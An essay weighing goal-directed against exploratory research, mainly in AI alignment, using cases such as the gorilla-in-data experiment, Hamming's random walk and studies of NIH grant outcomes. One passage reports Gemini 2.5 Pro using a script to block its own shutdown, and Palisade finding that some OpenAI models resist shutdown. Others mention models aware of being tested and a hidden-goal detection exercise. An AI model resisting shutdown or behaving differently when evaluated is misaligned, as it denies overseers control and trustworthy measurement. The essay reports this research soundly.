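People who favour focused research can accept that nobody foresees the largest discoveries. They argue that a good question makes surprises more likely and easier to spot.

### What an aim supplies

Researchers with a specific aim expect certain results, so they can notice when something different happens. Betley had trained his model only to write insecure code, so its low alignment score surprised him. An aim also gives researchers a baseline for comparison, which for Betley was the original GPT-4o, and a reason to build tests that can detect something unexpected, such as the grokking team's tests on unseen sums. It also keeps them working on one problem long enough for something odd to turn up. Betley's question about self-knowledge led him back to a training file that OpenAI had rejected.

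A case from heart physiology shows how much the expectation matters. In the 1970s Hilary Brown, Dario DiFrancesco and Susan Noble were measuring the electrical currents that drive the heartbeat, and found one so odd that the laboratory called it "funny". The current's timing and the voltages at which it appeared matched the leading theory almost exactly. But the theory also implied that the current would reverse direction once the voltage was negative enough, and it didn't. DiFrancesco later proved that it ran through a different class of channel than everybody had assumed.

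Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, take this as a case of data coming first, since the scientists had not set out to test the funny behaviour. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), including Denis Noble, who helped to build the theory in question, disagree in *Data bias*. They point out that many channels carry currents that keep growing in the same way, so the measurement was strange only to someone who held that particular model.

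Noble has a stake in the story, but his explanation of why anyone noticed is the better one. Yanai and Lercher concede much of it when they say that explorers need a thorough mental picture of what is normal. This weakens the case for aims a little, because a curious researcher who knows her field well has such a picture too. A stated question mostly makes the picture more precise, because "the current should reverse at about this voltage" is much easier to contradict than a general sense of how hearts behave.

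A focused task can lead to a discovery even when nothing surprises the researcher. Dario Amodei has said that when he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, his task was to build the best speech recognition system he could. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, gave it more data, and saw very consistent patterns. These led to his later work on scaling laws, the regular way in which models improve with size, data and computing power. He says he didn't really know that the patterns were unusual. He found them because the task gave him a number to track and a reason to keep changing the network and its training.

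### Hamming's sailor

The mathematician Richard Hamming gave a different argument for having aims, which is that they take a career further. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* he imagines a drunken sailor who staggers left or right at random. After n steps the sailor is typically about √n steps from where he began. If there is a pretty girl in one direction, his steps tend to go that way, and he covers a distance proportional to n. Hamming compares the girl to a vision of where one's work should go.

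The √n comes from a short calculation, which Meisel (2020), in *Quick notes on Random Walk*, sets out for astronomy students. Count each step as +1 or −1. The sailor's position is the sum of the steps, and its average is zero because the two directions are equally likely. To get a distance, square the sum:

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² = (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) + products of different steps

Each square equals 1, so the first bracket adds up to n. Each product of two different steps is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so the products average zero. The average squared distance is therefore n, and the typical distance is √n.

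Suppose the girl's influence is weak and the sailor steps towards her 55% of the time. On average he gains 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 of a step each time, or 0.1n after n steps. After 100 steps his average gain is 10, the same as the aimless sailor's typical distance. After 10,000 steps it is 1,000, compared with 100 for the aimless sailor. So a weak sense of direction hardly shows within one project but matters a lot over a working life, which is the timescale Hamming was talking about.

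But the picture measures only distance from the starting point, so it doesn't show what happens when the goal is in the wrong place. If the thing worth finding lies to the left and the girl stands on the right, the sailor with a goal is 1,000 steps further from it after 10,000 steps, while the aimless sailor has an even chance of having moved closer. With more than two directions, a goal that is 60 degrees off gives half the progress, and one at right angles gives none. Hamming advised his readers to try to foresee the future, while admitting that inventions can upset the most careful predictions. But his picture leaves out the possibility that the sailor learns something on the way that makes him turn round.

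The aimless sailor is also a poor model of a curious scientist, who doesn't pick a new direction at every step. Suppose she follows each interest for 100 steps and then turns at random. After 10,000 steps she has taken 100 strides of 100 steps each, so she is typically √100 × 100 = 1,000 steps from where she started, as far as the sailor with the weak goal. Darwin's curiosity, which stayed on one subject for decades, looks more like this than like the aimless sailor's walk.

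In his talk *You and Your Research*, Hamming called the idea that great work comes by luck "kind of a dumb thing to say" and asked why people shouldn't set out to do something significant. The sailor example supports him on that point, but it doesn't apply to lucky findings because it contains nothing for the sailor to find by accident.

### A question nobody else is asking

In 2017, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wrote advice to new researchers for the company's fellowship programme, later published as *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020). It describes two ways to choose what to work on. An idea-driven researcher reads a paper and thinks of a way to improve on its method. A goal-driven researcher picks a new ability that she wants an AI system to have and solves whatever stands in the way. Schulman recommends the goal-driven approach for most people. Researchers read the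 same papers and get similar ideas from them, so idea-driven work often duplicates someone else's, while an unusual goal leads to questions that nobody else is asking.

Schulman draws his evidence from his own career. As a doctoral student he first tried to get a robot to tie knots in rope. The project raised several unexpected subproblems, and his work on one of them, how to plan a robot's movements efficiently, became its most influential result. He then set out to make a simulated humanoid learn to run by trial and error. Around that time DeepMind showed that a method called Q-learning could master Atari video games, and many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and decided that it didn't suit running, so he stayed with a different family of methods. That work led to PPO, a training algorithm that is among his best-known work.

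The knot-tying story is a good example of a project with a specific goal that paid off in an area nobody had planned. But it is one successful person's account of his own success, and Schulman is arguing against small improvements on recent papers. Someone who explores an unusual topic out of curiosity also avoids working on what everyone else is doing, and may avoid it more thoroughly. His advice therefore bears on exploration only where he describes how a goal affects persistence. He thinks researchers give up on promising ideas too early more often than too late. Nanda's team has the opposite impression of its own field, where it sees people stuck for months on ideas that lead nowhere.

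Schulman also warns against taking a goal too literally. There is usually some dull way to reach a specific target, such as programming in so much knowledge about how to run that the program learns almost nothing by itself. He did a little of this to get the first signs of progress, but otherwise kept to methods that could work on other problems.

### The wrong score for a year's work

Nanda's team explicitly separates the stand-in from the real target. It says a project should have a "North Star", which is a stepping-stone goal that would leave people better prepared for advanced AI, and a proxy task that tracks progress towards it. A proxy task is suitable if success on it would persuade you that you had got closer to the North Star. The team learned this rule partly from its own failures to follow it.

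For much of 2024 the team worked on sparse autoencoders. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few items from a very large set, in the hope that each item will match a concept a person would recognise. Researchers can easily score it by measuring how closely the rewritten activity matches the original and how few items it uses, where fewer is better.

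The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what the improvement meant. A perfect match would have been wonderful but was never realistic, and nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be for the method to be useful, or what it would be useful for. Six months after the Anthropic paper that had drawn them to the method, the team felt they had learned little about whether it could do what they had hoped.

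Testing sparse autoencoders on tasks taught the team much more than reconstruction scores did. It had predicted that a classifier built on the recognisable features they find would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. The team cut back its work on them, and doubts that it could have made that decision with any confidence from the reconstruction scores. When Anthropic's researchers needed to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

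The team had a measurable target and made steady progress towards it, although this is often told as a lesson about curiosity. The target turned out to be the wrong one. The failed prediction about unfamiliar data is better evidence for the expectation mechanism, since the team learned something only after making a claim that could fail. The clearest successes of sparse autoencoders were in finding things nobody had specified, such as signs inside a model of whether it can recall facts about a particular person. The team still rates them highly for that kind of discovery, which an evaluation based only on predefined tasks would have missed.

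A smaller investigation shows a proxy question working as intended. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. A script in its environment made it possible to block the shutdown, and Gemini sometimes did so, even when instructed to allow it. The team wanted to know whether apparent misalignment can have a harmless explanation, so it read the model's written reasoning and found what looked like confusion between the instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resist even then, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

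### Do metrics crowd out understanding?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, and Nanda's team says the law applies to proxy tasks. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to regularly try to break their own proxies, to ask what they would overlook by watching only the proxy score, and to replace the task when it no longer tracks the North Star. It doesn't explain how researchers would know the task had stopped tracking the North Star without a way to test the North Star itself.

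*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, raises a different worry. Nanda's team wants to judge research both by how well it explains a model and by how much it changes a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. The post predicts that the second standard will crowd out the first, because a change in a number is much easier to show than a gain in understanding. Work on a model's internals also takes a lot of time and resources, yet it has to compete with easier methods such as rewriting the prompt. The work that survives is the work that beat the easier method, whether or not it explained anything.

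The post's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which translate a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic warns that the translation may describe things that aren't in the activity, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced which words. These are real weaknesses, but they don't show that a metric caused them, because a tool can fail to provide understanding even when nobody is optimizing for a metric.

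Nanda's team has a decent answer to the general charge, since a proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to find it. Success depends on working out what is happening inside the model, although the team notes that some solutions relied on clever searches of the training documents. The task can also be as simple as testing one prediction, such as "if this explanation is right, changing that part will have this effect". This doesn't remove the pressure the post describes, though. A group that has to beat a simple baseline every few weeks will drop some lines of work that needed longer, and it will never see what they would have become.

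### The gorilla in the data

The main objection to aims is that they blind people to what they aren't looking for. In one psychology experiment, viewers count the passes in a basketball video, and about half of them fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game and beat their chest. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) examined whether a hypothesis has the same effect on people analysing data.

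They made up a dataset of the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people, with men and women in separate files. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else from the data. The other group was asked only what they concluded. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a picture of a waving gorilla.

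| | Found the gorilla | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses to test | 5 of 19 (26%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| Open question only | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Yanai and Lercher describe the second group as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but their figure of 4.8 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is about 2.4, still a large difference. The sample is small. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau of the University of Amsterdam reanalysed the results. They found the data about six times more likely if hypotheses make students miss the gorilla than if hypotheses make no difference. When they also allowed for the possibility that hypotheses help, the factor fell to about three. Even at a factor of six, someone who started out undecided should still leave a 14% chance that there is no effect.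 Wagenmakers and Gronau think the effect is probably real and would like to see a bigger experiment.

Another possible explanation is that the first group simply had more to do. Three assigned tests take time and patience, and students who finish them may feel that the exercise is over. The students with hypotheses were also more likely to skip the exercise or give up early, although that difference could easily be due to chance. To tell whether the hypotheses blinded students or the extra work tired them, the experimenters would need a group with equally laborious tasks but no hypothesis.

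Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, criticize the design on other grounds. They compare it to a magician's misdirection, because the experimenter hides something, distracts the audience and then reveals what they missed. They also think a gorilla is a bad stand-in for a discovery. A meteorologist who overlooks a gorilla-shaped cloud has missed nothing about the weather, and everyone already knows what a gorilla looks like, whereas a real discovery often needs a new idea before anyone can see it. Their main objection is that nobody looks at data without a hypothesis, since every hunch and every choice of what to measure is a hypothesis of a kind.

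Yanai and Lercher have good replies to most of this. They wanted to test the distraction, and they used the gorilla only to tell whether a student had plotted the data, a basic step that also reveals outliers and clusters. They accuse their critics of stretching "hypothesis" to cover all thought. They use the word to mean an idea that someone sets out to test, and in that sense people can explore without one. The critics are right that a plot full of gorillas would teach little about discovery. But they are answering a larger claim than the experiment needs to support, which is that assigned questions can stop people from taking an easy look at the data.

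Felin and colleagues offer gravitational waves as an example of theory guiding research. Physicists predicted the waves long before anyone could detect them, built very sensitive instruments to look for them, and searched the data for the signal shapes that merging black holes or neutron stars should produce. It's hard to imagine finding the waves by browsing. But a search for predicted shapes seems unlikely to do well at finding one that nobody predicted, which is the danger the gorilla experiment illustrates.

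Yanai and Lercher's examples from their own laboratories support the case for focused work fairly well. A colleague assembled data on the evolution of the bacterium *E. coli* to find more support for their theory that it spreads into new environments step by step. The data showed that none of over 3,000 metabolic innovations had needed more than a single transfer of DNA from another organism, which they found much more interesting. A student collected data on the embryos of five worm species, hoping to find networks of genes, and found a distinctive stage of development instead. In both projects, the original question determined which data the researchers collected, and they made the discovery after they stopped insisting on that question.

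### Can people learn to keep their eyes open?

The advice to do "focused work with open eyes" can't be shown wrong if people decide whose eyes were open afterwards, based on which team noticed the anomaly. To be useful, the advice has to specify something a researcher can do before she knows whether there is anything to notice.

Telling people to stay alert doesn't seem to be enough. The students with hypotheses were explicitly invited to report anything else they could conclude, and 14 of 19 still missed the gorilla. Expertise may not protect people either. Felin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers put an image of a gorilla into lung scans, and 83% of expert radiologists looking for nodules overlooked it, although it was 48 times the size of a nodule. They presume that the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for anything unusual. Perhaps they would, but a radiologist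 who looks for everything unusual in every scan may well find fewer nodules.

A fixed routine looks more promising than an attitude. Everyone who followed a rule to plot the data before running any test would have seen the gorilla, whatever else was on their minds. AI researchers could similarly read a sample of a model's actual outputs even when the score is good, which would expose a boat that circles a lagoon. Schulman has a routine for what comes after noticing something. He writes down his ideas and results every day, condenses them every week or two, and often checks whether he followed up everything from the week before. He says that rereading the entries sometimes gives him an idea that hadn't occurred to him at the time. A supervisor could teach all of these habits, and could check that people keep them without waiting for a discovery.

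One person's good experience with a notebook can't settle whether these routines produce more discoveries. A version of the gorilla experiment could provide better evidence. A third group would receive the same three hypotheses, an instruction to plot everything first, and data with a less obvious anomaly that the plot shows only to someone who thinks about it. If that group did as well as the students with the open question, then having an aim would make people only slightly less observant, as long as they also followed the routine.

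*Principles of scientific research conduct, peer review, and publication*, an editor's guide for scientists, observes that investigators who notice an unexpected finding while testing a hypothesis may well leave it alone because it falls outside the project's scope. The guide also points out that a true surprise is hard to tell from experimental noise, so leaving the finding alone is often reasonable. Routines such as plotting, reading outputs and reviewing notes help with results that already exist, but they would not have covered the most useful thing Betley did, which was to ask his model to rate its own alignment. The low rating didn't exist until he asked for it.

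## What do studies of science at large show?

Funders keep records of ordinary projects as well as famous ones, so researchers can look for unexpected results across thousands of projects. Three large studies are relevant to the argument. Each measures a proxy for serendipity, and none includes scientists who worked without any research question.

### Papers that stray from their grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, has labelled its grants by disease, condition and research area since 2008. Most grants have several labels. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) used these labels to find out how often money for one subject leads to papers on another, much as Yaqub and Sampat had proposed in 2015.

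The study matched 90,962 NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2016, worth $94.1 billion, with papers that resulted from them, giving 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. The NIH assigns categories to grants but not to papers, so the researchers trained a program on the grant abstracts and used it to label the paper abstracts. A category counted as unexpected if the paper had it and the grant didn't.

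By this measure, 70% of papers had at least one unexpected category, and on average 40% of a paper's categories were unexpected. Some NIH categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the team also sorted them into 32 groups and counted only moves between groups. This lowered the figures to 58% and 33%, and allowing for labelling mistakes lowered them further to 55% and 30%. Only 13% of papers, or 11% with the grouped categories, shared no categories with their grant. Most medical papers therefore stray a little from their grant's description, but few depart from it entirely.

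However, a new category is weak evidence of an accidental discovery. A team with a grant for one disease may have planned from the start to try its method on another without saying so in the abstract. A paper can also acknowledge several grants. The 1.25 million pairs contain only about 716,000 different papers, an average of 1.75 grants per paper, so work planned in detail under one grant can look unexpected when paired with another.

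The measure also misses surprises that don't change the subject. Barry Marshall was trying to grow stomach bacteria when they finally grew on the forgotten plates. If the NIH had funded the grokking team to study how small networks learn arithmetic, the resulting paper would still have been on that subject. Aslan and colleagues had two experts label 38 pairs by hand, and the experts agreed that the disease had changed in 18 of the 19 cases the program had flagged. That confirms that the subject changed, but nobody asked the scientists whether they were surprised. The team suggests asking them as a next step.

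Straying doesn't seem to lead to more influential work either. If it did, we would expect it to be more common among the most cited papers. But when the team looked only at the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of papers, the results changed by 1.4% at most.

The team then compared different kinds of grants, adjusting for the other characteristics it had data on. The table uses the stricter, grouped categories and gives differences in percentage points. For comparison, the averages are 58% and 33%.

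| | Chance that a paper strays at all | Share of its categories that are unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Grant answered a targeted call | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| Grant concerned a disease | −1.2 | −3.9 |
| Grant was for clinical research | +2.1 | −1.8 |
| Standard grant for a scientist's own project | −6.6 | −4.8 |
| Each extra $1 million | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Each extra year from the grant's start to the paper | +1.0 | +0.6 |

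Research aimed at a disease strayed slightly less than other research (second row), as Vannevar Bush would have expected. The first row would have surprised him. In a targeted call, the NIH sets aside money for a narrow area and invites proposals, which is close to planned science, yet papers from those grants strayed slightly more. Part of this difference comes from the kinds of grant involved, since the gap in the first column shrank to 2.6 points when the team adjusted for them in more detail. The study has no figure for grant length, but papers published later in a grant strayed a little more. This could mean that researchers drift over time or that work on a new subject takes longer to publish.

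All these differences are small compared with the averages. Yaqub had argued that the case for untargeted science would look weaker if accidents were just as common in targeted research. On this rough measure, scientists who accept somebody else's target get unplanned results about as often per paper as those who choose their own, which mildly supports focused work. But the scientists who chose their own subjects also wrote detailed proposals, so the study compares two sources of aims and can't show what would happen if scientists had no aim.

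### Moving the journals

Around 1981, many university libraries in North America moved some of their journals for reasons unrelated to science. They shelved journals alphabetically by title, but the old cataloguing rules put titles containing an organisation's name under that name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* therefore stood among the As. A new edition of the rules dropped this exception, and the journal moved to the Js.

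*Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2.4 million papers that 523,511 scientists at 115 universities published between 1978 and 1997, when scientists found most of their reading on library shelves. When a library rearranged its shelves, anyone looking for a journal that had moved walked past different journals, which nobody had chosen for their relevance. The study treated this as a natural experiment and compared universities that had already rearranged their shelves with those that hadn't yet.

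The move did affect what people read. Between 1977 and 1983, scientists who had cited a journal that moved became less likely to cite journals near its old place and more likely to cite those near its new one. The change was largest for the nearest journals. After their library changed over, scientists were 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, up from about 69%.

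The team's main question came from Pasteur's remark about prepared minds, which some historians take to mean open minds and others take to mean experienced ones. The team measured openness as the share of a scientist's earlier citations that went to fields other than the one they had cited most. It measured depth of experience as the share of a scientist's earlier papers that were in the field where they had published most.

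It also measured how innovative papers were, on an index from −1 to 1. A paper scores above zero if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had replaced that work, and below zero if they tend to cite both.

After the reshelving, the most open scientists were about 3% more likely than the least open to cite an unfamiliar journal, and 8% more likely to publish a paper that scored above zero. Scientists with the most concentrated experience were about 2% less likely than those with the least to cite unfamiliar journals, and relied more on familiar ones. There was no clear change in how often they published innovative papers.

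The 8% is the difference between the two ends of the scale, a scientist who cited only other fields and one who cited no other fields. In absolute terms, it is 3.3 percentage points. Two scientists whose openness differs by a fifth of the scale would differ by less than one percentage point, too little for either to notice in her own career.

The libraries gave hundreds of thousands of people extra chance encounters, but Nahm and colleagues found no detectable effect on their measure of innovativeness across all scientists. This weakens the argument that exploration works by exposing people to more strange things. Extra chance encounters seem to help only some of the people who have them.

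The cause of the difference is less clear. The timing of the reshelving was close to random, but how open each scientist was wasn't. People who cite many fields may simply spend more time browsing. The team found broadly similar results when it followed the same scientists over time, which suggests that openness isn't just a fixed trait. It also took the larger gains among younger scientists as support, but younger scientists differ from older ones in many ways.

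There is also a more mundane explanation for the result for experienced scientists. The move made their usual journals harder to find, and specialists who already had plenty of photocopies could do without the trip. The dates are also uncertain, because the team could establish when the change happened at only 49 of the 115 libraries and assumed 1981 for the rest, though the results held up when it left those out.

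The study still helps define "open eyes." Its scientists were mostly looking for something when they passed the unfamiliar journals, so it describes accidents during directed searches. The gorilla experiment was about a brief distraction, but this result depended on how widely a scientist had read over the years, and telling someone to stay alert on the day can't supply that.

But an unfamiliar journal is different from an anomalous result. Spotting the "funny" heart current took exact knowledge of one theory, and wide reading in other fields wouldn't have helped. The study's measure of depth doesn't capture that kind of knowledge, since a scientist with only three papers gets the highest possible score if all three are in one field. The analysis does adjust for how much each scientist had published. Still, the study doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at noticing strange results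 in their own experiments.

### Long horizons and forgiven failures

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied for an NIH grant to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He got the grant and put nearly all of his effort into the third project. If it had failed, he would probably have lost his funding. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

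Capecchi had a definite goal throughout, so the story isn't about aimless exploration. It is about what a funder does to people who gamble. The economist Gustavo Manso had a theory of this, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a scientist's usual method gives her a good result in half of all funding periods. A new method would either always work or never work, and she thinks it has a 40% chance. If she tries it in the first period, her chance of a good result then falls from 50% to 40%. But she learns which kind of method it is, and in the second period she can keep it if it worked or go back to the old one. Her chance of a good result in the second period is

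0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

A researcher who tries the new method can expect 1.1 good results over both periods, instead of 1 if she stays with the old one. She has a reason to try it if her funder overlooks a bad first period and judges her on the second, but a funder who drops her after a bad first period gives her a reason to stay with the old method.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) looked for this effect in the careers of real scientists. The private Howard Hughes Medical Institute says it funds "people, not projects". At the time, most of its appointments lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of funding to wind down their work. The usual NIH grant paid for a specific project over three to five years, and a scientist whose renewal failed got no further money.

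The team followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, along with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on NIH funding. It gave more weight to the prize-winners who most resembled the institute's scientists before the appointments, then compared how much each group's output changed.

On the team's preferred estimate, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. It increased the number among the most cited 5% in their field by 55%, and roughly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. Appointed scientists also moved further from their earlier subjects. The applications they still made to the NIH scored worse than the comparison group's, which is consistent with riskier proposals, though the scientists may also have put less effort into them.

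The scientists also produced more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. The team estimates about a third more and regards this as good evidence of risk-taking, because an institute that only selected people who were already going to succeed wouldn't be expected to increase their failures. But with comparable adjustments, the scientists' total output also rose by about a quarter, so flops became only slightly more common per paper. The doubling of their top papers is stronger evidence that they worked differently.

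The two groups took four or five years to diverge. Until then the comparison group kept pace and was briefly ahead in highly cited papers, though that lead could be chance because the study had so few scientists. An evaluation after three years would have found no effect from the programme.

The main doubt is whether the institute made these scientists better or just chose well. Nintil, a blog on how science works, points out that before their appointments they had already published more than twice as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. The institute's panels read the candidates' work closely and considered their plans. The team's statistical model, which used measures such as publication counts and funding, accounted for only about 16% of the variation in who was selected. A lucky scientist and an exceptional one can have the same record, but a panel that knows their work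 may be able to tell them apart. If it appoints the exceptional one, the lucky one's results will fall back in later years, and the statistics would count the whole difference as an effect of the appointment.

A simpler before-and-after comparison of the two groups gives an increase of about 44% in top 1% papers, which would still be large but is less than half the headline figure. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the higher estimate because the simpler method doesn't account for the different paths the groups were on before the appointments.

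The institute also funded its scientists generously, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The study can't separate the effect of longer time horizons from that of larger budgets, expert feedback or freedom to change course. The team warns that the programme might not work on a larger scale, since only exceptional scientists were eligible and the feedback took much of other exceptional scientists' time.

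The study asked eight current or former investigators what they had done with their freedom. Some were eager to start something new, and some waited until their first renewal before branching out. For others, existing projects opened up new opportunities, which the appointment made easier to pursue. This last group had slack, meaning free time and money alongside their focused work. Since the institute appoints people who already have a research programme, the study is better evidence for slack and patience than for exploring without a question.

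### Fewer, richer grants and the penalty for risk

The NIH has a similar programme, the Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists five years of generous funding based on their record and a broad research outline. Nintil also reviews an evaluation of 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006. The evaluation had 94 experts rate the scientists' best papers, and they judged the award-winners' work clearly better than that of similar scientists with ordinary grants. But for the same money, the NIH could have funded enough ordinary grants to produce about twice as many papers, with more citations in total.

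An earlier report on the programme included interviews with 21 winners, of whom seven had changed what they were working on and six thought their project had failed. Of the applicants who missed out on the award, 80% still pursued their idea at least in part, using other grants or no funding. Ordinary grants evidently leave some unofficial room to pursue other ideas, as they did for Capecchi, so the comparison between funding people and funding projects is less clear-cut than it sounds.

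Unofficial slack may have a price. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard grant between 1980 and 2015 to see which ones the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest:

| Sign of risk | Fall in the chance of renewal (percentage points) |
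|---|---|
| Papers that disrupt earlier work | 11.1 |
| Extreme results, good or bad | 9.5 |
| Moving away from one's own earlier research | 6.9 |
| Studying something unlike what others in the field study | 4.0 |

The third row matters most here, because a scientist who drops her plan to follow an anomaly will often appear to be moving away from her earlier research. The penalty was larger for inexperienced investigators and in newer areas of research. Novelty, however, was associated with a higher chance of renewal, so reviewers seem to like new subjects but dislike risk.

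The reviewers may still be right, since many risky projects deserve to end. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the penalty is too harsh, partly because patents cited papers from risky grants more often when those grants were renewed. But they inferred how risky a grant was from the papers it produced, so a sensible project that went badly could count as risky. They also studied only scientists who had already won a grant, and the penalty among all applicants may be larger.

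Giving people more time may not be enough to make them bolder. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered a representative sample of American academics imaginary grants of random size and length and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure, which protects their jobs. Both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed. These are answers to a hypothetical question, but they suggest why the Howard Hughes programme might work. Its scientists were mostly established and knew that one bad period wouldn't end their careers.

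### Years in a laboratory, days on a computer

Alignment experiments are much faster than most of the experiments these studies cover. The forgotten grokking run took about a week, and Evans's group needed only 200 examples to give a model a 19th-century persona. In Manso's terms, the first period may take an alignment researcher a few days instead of several years. She needs far less protection to try something unlikely, since she can return to her main project the day after it fails.

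However, finding out whether an idea is any good often takes much longer than running one experiment. The institute's scientists had to learn new subjects and rebuild their laboratories around them, and a new line of work in alignment can also take months to judge, as sparse autoencoders did. Based on that delay, the five-year horizon might shrink to months in alignment, but nobody has measured it.

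Fast feedback also strengthens the case for a rival approach, that of starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. Nintil describes a 2015 mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs this way. Nintil objects that scientists decide what to propose partly by how long they expect funding to last, so a funder who ends projects quickly will never receive proposals for slow ones. This is a serious problem when a fair test takes five years, but a smaller one when most ideas show some promise within weeks. Even then, the policy would lose the ideas that take longer.

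The value of unexpected results carries over less well to alignment. If a diabetes grant leads to a cancer treatment, the public still gains, and the NIH can reasonably count the grant as a success. In alignment, a finding that strays from the problem may not help at all. An alignment version of the study by Aslan and colleagues would have to record what the stray papers were about as well as how many there were.

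Citations are a doubtful guide to a discovery's importance. The Howard Hughes study counts highly cited papers as successes, and by that standard grokking was a success. The audit that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading safety score could matter more than many highly cited papers, even if hardly anyone cites it.

The scientists in these studies also differ from Rumbelow and Watkins, who were trainees when they found the glitch tokens. Most of the evidence that patience helps comes from scientists who were already outstanding, and the survey found bolder plans only among professors with secure jobs. Rumbelow and Watkins had neither advantage, but asking a model to repeat a few odd strings took them very little effort, so they could risk failure without anyone's permission.

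## How would each view divide research time?

The studies of science at large suggest that researchers benefit from free time alongside a project, but none measured how much. A researcher could divide her week into focused work, time to look into anomalies that come up in that work, and open-ended exploration.

| Budget | If the case for focused work is right | If the case for exploration is right |
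|---|---|---|
| Aimed work | Most of the week, on a question tied to a goal | A smaller share, mainly to test what exploration turned up |
| Slack | Protected hours, because most surprises come from aimed work | Few fixed limits, since an anomaly can become the next project |
| Open-ended exploration | Short blocks with an end date | The largest share, for as long as the subject keeps yielding something |

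The two sides seldom say how many hours they would give to exploration and to focused research. Two small models, with invented figures, can show what the split would depend on.

### Splitting a 40-hour week

Suppose x hours of focused research are worth a√x and y hours of open-ended exploration are worth b√y, where a and b measure how productive the researcher is at each. Quadrupling the hours spent on either then only doubles its value. This is a simple way to model people trying their best ideas first.

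One more hour of aimed work then adds about a/(2√x), and one more hour of exploration adds about b/(2√y). If one of these is larger, she should move an hour towards it, so the best split is the one that makes them equal:

a/√x = b/√y, and therefore x/y = (a/b)²

If she is twice as productive at aimed work (a/b = 2), she should give it four times as many hours, or 32 hours of aimed work and 8 of exploration. A ratio of 3 gives 36 hours and 4 hours, and a ratio of 1 gives 20 hours each.

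With a = 2 and b = 1, splitting the time into 32 hours of aimed work and 8 of exploration is worth 14.1 units. An equal split is worth 13.4, and 40 hours of aimed work are worth 12.6. Getting the split wrong by a few hours makes very little difference, but doing no exploration lowers the total by about a tenth. A single hour of exploration recovers more than half of that loss. This result comes partly from the choice of formula, because a square root rises very steeply at the start. Anyone who doubts that the first hour of exploration is so valuable should doubt the conclusion too.

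The answer changes if returns are linear, meaning that the fortieth hour is as useful as the first. If an hour of aimed work is always worth twice as much as an hour of exploration, she should do no exploration. The same holds if aimed work is only 1% better. Linear returns are plausible over short periods. Someone who has just got access to a model that nobody has studied could reasonably do nothing but explore for a week, but over a year they would probably run out of good things to try.

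Neither formula fits work that takes time to get going. Christina Lu's project on the Assistant might never have got started with only eight hours every Friday. But eight hours a week adds up to 416 hours a year, enough for five two-week blocks of full-time work.

### When is an anomaly worth two hours?

Slack needs a different calculation, because anomalies arrive one at a time. Suppose that checking one takes 2 hours, and that if it turns out to matter, the finding is worth 300 hours of ordinary work. Checking is worthwhile when

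chance that it matters × value > cost

With a 2% chance, the expected value of checking is 6 hours, which is more than the 2 hours it takes, so she should check. With a 0.5% chance, the expected value is only 1.5 hours, so she should carry on with her project. The break-even chance is 2/300, or 1 in 150.

A first check is rarely conclusive, and the follow-up also takes time. If she would need another 100 hours to establish the finding, its net value is 200 hours and the break-even chance rises to 1%. An anomaly with a 2% chance is still worth checking. She doesn't have to commit those 100 hours at the start, because she can stop as soon as she finds a bug.

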